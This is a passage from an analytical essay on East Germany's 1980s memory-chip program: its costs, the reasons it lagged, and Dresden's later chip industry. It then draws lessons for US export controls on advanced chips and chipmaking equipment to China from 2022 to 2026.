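Officials hoped to recover some of the money by exporting entire chip factories to countries that were even further behind. By December 1988 Zeiss was working on a study for a 256-kilobit plant in Poland, worth about 100 million rubles and DM 250 million. It was also discussing projects in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union, China and Brazil. But a buyer needed to know which machines the process required, and many of these had been smuggled. In 1989 a Dresden manager compiled a list of equipment and suppliers for the University of São Paulo. An informant at Zeiss told the Stasi, which intervened to protect its sources and paid the informant a bonus of 1,000 marks.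 In June, Biermann and a senior ministry official agreed to export factories only where this would not reveal how the GDR had obtained its equipment. None of the projects came about before the state collapsed.

The program was not large enough to bankrupt the GDR on its own. Foreign creditors had to be paid in hard currency, and Ronneberger estimated that the program's imports cost almost DM 2 billion between 1986 and 1990, or about DM 400 million a year. That was a heavy burden for a country short of hard currency, but KoKo was bringing in several times as much.

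The indirect costs were probably greater. As early as 1983, Zeiss was meeting only about 40 percent of the demand for its microscopes and optical measuring instruments, which had traditionally earned it hard currency. The Politburo nevertheless committed the combine to thousands of additional jobs in military and high-technology work. A secret study by the GDR's Central Institute for Economic Sciences concluded that the billions spent on the memory chip had not paid off. By Park's account, the institute also found that this spending had held back the rest of the electronics industry by leaving it short of money. Zatlin calls the 1983 decision a "gamble for resurrection," a finance term for a very risky investment by a debtor whom only a large win can save. The description fits, though it implies that the GDR was already in serious trouble when it made the decision.

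### Why the gap stayed open

The embargo made equipment more expensive, deprived East German engineers of the manufacturers' help and kept out the high-current implanters they needed for volume production. But it also protected the GDR's market from Western competition. The other Comecon countries could not easily buy Western computers, and the GDR often made profits of up to 50 percent on the computers it sold them, according to Olaf Klenke, one of the historians whom Dale reviews. When the GDR was about to start series production of a 16-bit chip, COCOM removed that type from its embargo list, and the intended customers could buy from the West instead.

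Siemens had plenty of money, free access to equipment and a license from Toshiba, but it reached mass production of the one-megabit chip only in 1988, about two years after Toshiba. A strong Western company could thus be two years late without any of the GDR's handicaps, which leaves three or four years of the GDR's planned lag to explain.

Many writers blame central planning. Katja Hoyer argues in *How East Germany lost the battle for technology* (Engelsberg Ideas) that state control stifled innovation and made it depend on political whim. The cuts of 1971 and the sudden order of 1986 both fit this. Klenke objects that the same system had produced decades of rapid growth, so planning as such cannot explain the later decline. That rebuts the idea that planned economies never innovate, but it is less convincing for chips. Stokes observes that growth was moving from industries such as steel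 and cement, which benefit from concentration, to ones that depend on flexible links between many producers. Central planning could be bad for these newer sources of growth even if it was tolerable for steel and cement.

The pause between 1971 and 1977 is not enough to explain the lag that the party measured at the end of it, although the two were about the same length. The program was already behind in 1970, and a late start does not explain why heavy spending later failed to close the gap. Klenke argues that each generation of chips required more money and organization than the last, so catching up kept getting harder.

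Buthmann, who worked in an optoelectronics institute in the 1980s, puts much of the blame on the Stasi. Its officers influenced appointments and promotions, and they restricted what researchers could know. They also wanted to trace every faulty product to an individual, which gave people a good reason to hide mistakes. Hiding mistakes is especially harmful in chipmaking, because yields improve only when engineers find and discuss faults. Rules designed for weapons spread to civilian work. The argument is persuasive for Zeiss, but Walter Süß, who wrote the foreword to the book, concedes that only studies of other industries could show how general the problem was. Some of the secrecy also followed from the embargo, because the GDR had to hide smuggled machines.

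Barkleit's main explanation is that the GDR tried to do without the international division of labor. It made 50 to 83 percent of the types of microelectronic components it needed, depending on the estimate, while West Germany made 20 to 30 percent. The GDR therefore produced many different components in small numbers, which kept unit costs high. Klenke accepts this explanation but denies that the GDR chose this course freely, and Barkleit largely agrees in a later book. The GDR did have some choice, though. Its leaders objected to importing chips from Czechoslovakia, supposedly because the chips were backward, and Dale suspects that the leaders also wanted to keep a monopoly within Comecon.

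Small scale explains the costs better than the other explanations do. Better planning and a less intrusive Stasi would have raised yields, and legal imports would have made the machines cheaper. But a factory making 100,000 chips a year could not have matched the prices of one that made as many in a day. The embargo and Soviet secrecy were much of the reason the scale was so small, and planning helps to explain why nobody stopped a project that could not cover its costs.

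Stokes suggests that the GDR should have concentrated on simpler components and left the most advanced chips to the Americans and Japanese. Dale is skeptical, because microelectronics mattered to weapons and to almost every export industry. Stokes seems right about memory, at least. The machine-tool controls that justified the program in 1977 did not need the newest chips, and in 1985 a South Korean company was offering older ones for about half the domestic price.

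### The engineers and Dresden after 1990

The U61000 was a considerable engineering achievement. The Dresden center had a working sample 31 months after the Politburo's decision, despite the disruption of 1986 and a chronic shortage of materials. Barkleit, who harshly criticizes the program as a whole, still counts the GDR among the few countries that could develop highly integrated memory chips and produce them in series. Park calls the engineers' work masterly. These judgments are compatible with the cost figures, because a good team can develop a chip even if its country cannot afford to manufacture it.

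The engineers' skills remained useful after East Germany ceased to exist. In 1991 ten people associated with the Dresden center founded a company, MPD, to keep part of the business from being shut down, and it was profitable within months. The American chipmaker AMD later built a factory in Dresden and had invested about $6 billion there by 2007. By 2019 the regional industry association, Silicon Saxony, had about 350 members, including companies, research institutes and public bodies.

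The Politburo's decision of 1986 deserves only part of the credit for Dresden's success in attracting a chip industry. Park credits the decision because the program left behind many trained specialists, who were surely an attraction. But Dresden had been training chip engineers since 1961, and the government of reunified Germany heavily subsidized investment in the east. Even so, by 1997 eastern Germany had only 17 percent as many people working in research and development as in 1989, according to Dale. Erfurt and Frankfurt an der Oder also had experienced chip workers, but neither city attracted an industry on Dresden's scale.

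## What the case implies for chip controls on China, 2022–2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. People on both sides of the debate cite the Cold War, but they mostly mean the Soviet Union. One exception, Klement on Investing's *The benefits of industrial espionage…are large*, is an article about productivity. It cites an estimate that without espionage East German productivity would have been 13.3 percentage points lower by the end of the Cold War, and adds that China gained about as much on the United States in only ten years, from 2001 to 2011. That comparison covers whole economies, not chips. Augustine, Stokes and Zatlin published their work on East Germany well before the American controls began, so any lesson for China is an inference from their evidence.

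### The American controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, and of equipment for making advanced chips. The journal American Affairs gives the threshold for DRAM equipment as 18 nanometers, where a smaller number means a finer, more advanced manufacturing process. American toolmakers had to pull their American staff out of Chinese plants. COCOM had needed every member's consent, but this time Washington acted first and negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands afterwards. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of COCOM with the present controls, reports that Chinese firms stocked up on machines in the meantime.

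BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, after Nvidia began selling Chinese customers chips that stayed just below the limits. It changed the limits and required licenses for shipments to 43 more countries, where subsidiaries of Chinese companies might be buying chips. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast DRAM that feed data to an AI processor.

In January 2026 the government partly reversed its policy. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for exporting Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, to China, so officials now decide case by case. For any given chip, an exporter may ship to China at most half the number it has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples first.

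Chinese companies could still rent more advanced American chips in data centers abroad. BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on November 15, and it took effect on November 19. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold equal to roughly 760 H200s. Data centers already doing this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses unless the buyer is American-owned.

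On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations on its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to sell them American technology. Megaspeed is a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American computing power. Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, cites reports that the department had stalled the listing for months.

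### Chinese output

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), based in Hefei, is the closest Chinese counterpart to the Dresden program because it makes DRAM. In early 2025 the research firm TechInsights examined one of CXMT's newest chips. TechPowerUp, reporting the result, put the company about three years behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The chip was made with a 16-nanometer process, nominally finer than the limit BIS had been trying to enforce since 2022. It measured 67 square millimeters, compared with 57 for the U61000, and stored about 16,000 times as much data.

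The three-year lag is shorter than the five to six years the GDR was planning for, and the commercial difference is even greater. The GDR had to sell its 256-kilobit chip to its own factories at three percent of cost. Akhter (2026) reports in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* that Apple, Dell and HP were evaluating CXMT's memory last summer, even though the Pentagon had designated it a Chinese military company. DRAM prices had roughly quadrupled since the previous fall, so the buyers' interest does not prove that CXMT could compete in a normal market. Akhter, a Microsoft lawyer who wants CXMT on the Entity List, fears that customers like these would turn it into a global competitor.

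CXMT can probably still make some progress with the machines it can get. It cannot get the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. But ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* points out that Micron long did without them by patterning the same layer in several steps, and that Micron's next process used EUV for only one layer.

China is weaker in AI processors. Huawei designs the leading Chinese ones, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says SMIC also makes 5-nanometer chips, but at a much lower yield than TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, which was then at 3 nanometers. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes yields, so outsiders have to guess at output. The Council very generously assumed that Huawei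 would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the computing power of Huawei's output would be only 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

China may lack the high-bandwidth memory to make even two million chips. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that Chinese output of this memory in 2026 would be enough for about 600,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's older H100, assuming eight stacks per chip and a yield of 70 percent. The article puts the output at 7 million "dies," or single pieces of silicon, but the arithmetic works only if these are finished stacks, which contain eight or more dies each. If they were single dies, they would supply fewer than 80,000 AI chips. Stockpiles of foreign memory could fill some of the gap for a while.

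China is furthest behind in production equipment, as the GDR was. According to American Affairs, Huawei has pressed SMIC to make its most advanced designs by stretching foreign machines to their limits. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing*, a commentary against the controls, puts China's self-sufficiency in chip equipment at 13.6 percent in 2024, with a target of about 50 percent for 2025. The East German party's 1989 timetable also consisted largely of targets. But China is putting far more people and money into the problem than East Germany did. Huawei's center for developing chipmaking equipment alone has about 30,000 employees, many of whom used to work for foreign toolmakers.

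### "Controls keep a rival behind"

The embargo caused only part of the GDR's lag. Small scale, central planning and Soviet secrecy also contributed, so the case only partly supports this lesson.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* says that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it needed but could not absorb it. In one case, the managers of a chemical plant made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns counterclockwise. The Dresden engineers, by contrast, could adapt a foreign process to their own machines, and their difficulties began with yield and volume.

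A Pentagon estimate cited in the same article points the other way. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The Pentagon wanted tighter controls, so it had a motive to find a large effect. But if the figure is even roughly right, access to Western technology helped the Soviets a good deal, and a tighter embargo would have kept them further behind.

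China is a better test than either country. It has money, scale, competing firms and engineers with experience abroad, yet SMIC still has trouble getting past 7 nanometers without EUV machines. That is stronger evidence for controls on equipment than anything in the East German record. The EUV machine is much like the high-current implanter that the GDR failed to obtain in 1988, because almost nobody makes it and a false buyer would not be credible.

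A Hoover Institution paper objects that innovation depends more on how a country organizes its economy than on trade restrictions, and argues that China would lag anyway because it has some of the Soviet Union's organizational problems. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes Chinese firms as very good at absorbing technology, which seems closer to the truth given CXMT's progress. Controls can still matter in that case, because an embargo on machines has more effect on a country that could have used them than on one that could not. But a capable country is also more likely to build its own machines.

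### "Controls provoke self-reliance"

The GDR tried to make nearly everything itself and ended up with a working chip but no competitive industry. Self-reliance under an embargo can therefore be a sign that the embargo is expensive for its target, not that it has failed.

China's prospects are much better, though. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* credits China with a protected home market and vast production capacity, so its firms can spread their costs as the GDR never could. They also have foreign customers, whereas Soviet-made computers rarely crossed borders even within the Eastern bloc, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. China already supplies about 80 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and accounts for about the same share of solar cell exports. But neither industry depended on a machine that China could not buy, so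 they are only a partial guide to chips.

Many critics believe that the controls made China try harder. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that they led China to increase its subsidies and might produce breakthroughs that leapfrog current technology. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, covers a report with a similar finding. It is hard to know how much of the effort the controls caused, because China was already subsidizing chips heavily before 2022. The GDR's case is also ambiguous, because the country had lived with the embargo since its foundation and the decision of 1977 owed more to worries about machine-tool exports than to the embargo.

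The GDR offers a precedent for undercutting a rival's industry by selling to its customers. COCOM in effect did this when it freed 16-bit chips for export just before the GDR could mass-produce its own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a similar argument for selling AI chips to China. He says tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance, while sales would keep China dependent on American computing power. Huang has a commercial interest in these sales, but the COCOM episode suggests that foreign sales can undercut a domestic industry.

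Selling chips to undercut a domestic industry is less likely to work on China. Beijing can keep American chips out of its market, and Rhodium Group describes it as trying to do without them to help its own industry. An H200 can train AI models on the day it is installed, so the United States would be giving up much more than COCOM did with an aging 16-bit chip.

### "A showpiece is not mass production"

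Honecker received a U61000 in 1988, but East German factories were not due to mass-produce the chip until 1992. Judging a new Chinese chip therefore requires knowing what share of the chips work, how much each one costs and how many the factory makes. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7-nanometer chip from SMIC, and American politicians took it as proof that the controls had failed. The phone was on general sale, so its chip was well past the stage the U61000 had reached, but the launch provided no information about yield or cost. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese AI model that cut Nvidia's market value by about $600 billion in January 2025, was even weaker evidence about Chinese chips, because DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips.

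Unit cost matters less for AI chips than it did for the U61000. A DRAM buyer can usually get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere, but a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia may have to accept an expensive substitute. One expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* thinks a Chinese firm could need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's cut-down H800 chips to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That is wasteful but possible, and the Chinese state can afford far more waste than the GDR could.

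Volume is therefore the most informative of the three, and yield matters mainly because it limits volume. If SMIC has a fixed number of suitable machines and only half of its chips work, it will deliver half as many as it would if they all worked, however much the state is willing to pay.

### "Smuggling cannot build an industry"

Despite years of smuggling, the GDR never learned to make memory chips cheaply. But a smuggled AI chip provides computing power at once, even if the buyer has no factory that could make one. A closer East German parallel to such chips is the Digital Equipment computers that KoKo bought, which helped engineers design the one-megabit chip even though the GDR was far from able to build such computers itself.

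Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. China's own memory makers could not supply memory for that many in 2026, according to the AI Frontiers estimate.

Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports server imports from Taiwan 75 times as large as the exports Taiwan reports to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them. Servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI servers. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, so the figures are good evidence of a large flow through third countries but cannot confirm the 1.5 gigawatts.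 That estimate rests partly on private sources, and the authors' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells such data.

Until November, renting chips abroad achieved the same thing legally. But smuggling and renting only work while the supply continues, because AI chips become outdated within a few years and using them teaches nobody how to make the next ones. Access to rented chips can also end suddenly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They also point out that Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

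### Pressure on allied firms

Toshiba's behavior in 1988 suggests that American pressure can work on a foreign company with little action by the company's own government. Toshiba had far more to lose in the United States than its East German contract was worth. But Toshiba had already delivered by then, and the East Germans kept what they had learned from it.

Pressure may be more useful where the buyer still needs the seller after the sale. Chipmaking machines require regular maintenance, and American officials have negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML from servicing their machines at Chinese plants. Toshiba's history also shows why it is important to treat competitors alike. Its machine-tool subsidiary turned down the Soviet order for propeller-milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment.

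China has much more to offer than the GDR did. It is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* notes that Dutch controls cover only a few products and do not name China as a country of concern. An allied firm that obeys Washington today might well lose more than Toshiba risked by defying it.

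### What a delay of months is worth

In memory chips, the GDR's lag mattered because prices had collapsed by the time it could produce anything. The lags in AI are far shorter. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap between Chinese and competing models at up to nine months. How much a nine-month lag matters depends largely on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop the next generation of AI. If models soon become able to build their successors without human help, a small lead could quickly become decisive. If the effects are gradual, a rival nine months behind gets roughly the same benefits nine months later.

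The AI company Anthropic takes the first possibility seriously and wants tighter controls. It also argues that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development for safety only if China slows down too. Huang regards self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. Both have a commercial interest in the policy, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Huang sells to them.

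Others want tighter controls for more conventional reasons. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, makes a similar argument about selling the chips openly. The Institute for Progress calculated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China its B30A, a newer chip than the H200.

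Charles Wessner is a more moderate critic than Huang. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), he accepts that controls can delay China but thinks they cannot secure lasting American leadership, and he recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. Defenders could agree with nearly all of this, since many of them want a delay. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue that the present controls let technology leak to China and also weaken American firms' incentive to invest, a criticism that is more awkward for both sides.

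Rhodium Group estimated how two possible American policies might affect the gap in computing power, measured as the amount installed in the United States divided by the amount available to Chinese firms. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the government enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses. Both scenarios assume that the government closes the unregulated routes to American chips.

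| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two is most likely. In its figures, strict controls make the most difference if Chinese factories do badly, and by 2030 the growth of Chinese output could matter as much as American policy. The figures are also consistent with Huang's argument. If strict controls caused Chinese output to grow quickly, and it would otherwise have grown slowly, the gap in 2030 would be five times under either policy. The United States would have gained only a temporary advantage, with a gap of 12 times instead of 7 in 2027. That could still be worth having for someone who expects self-improving AI within a year or two.
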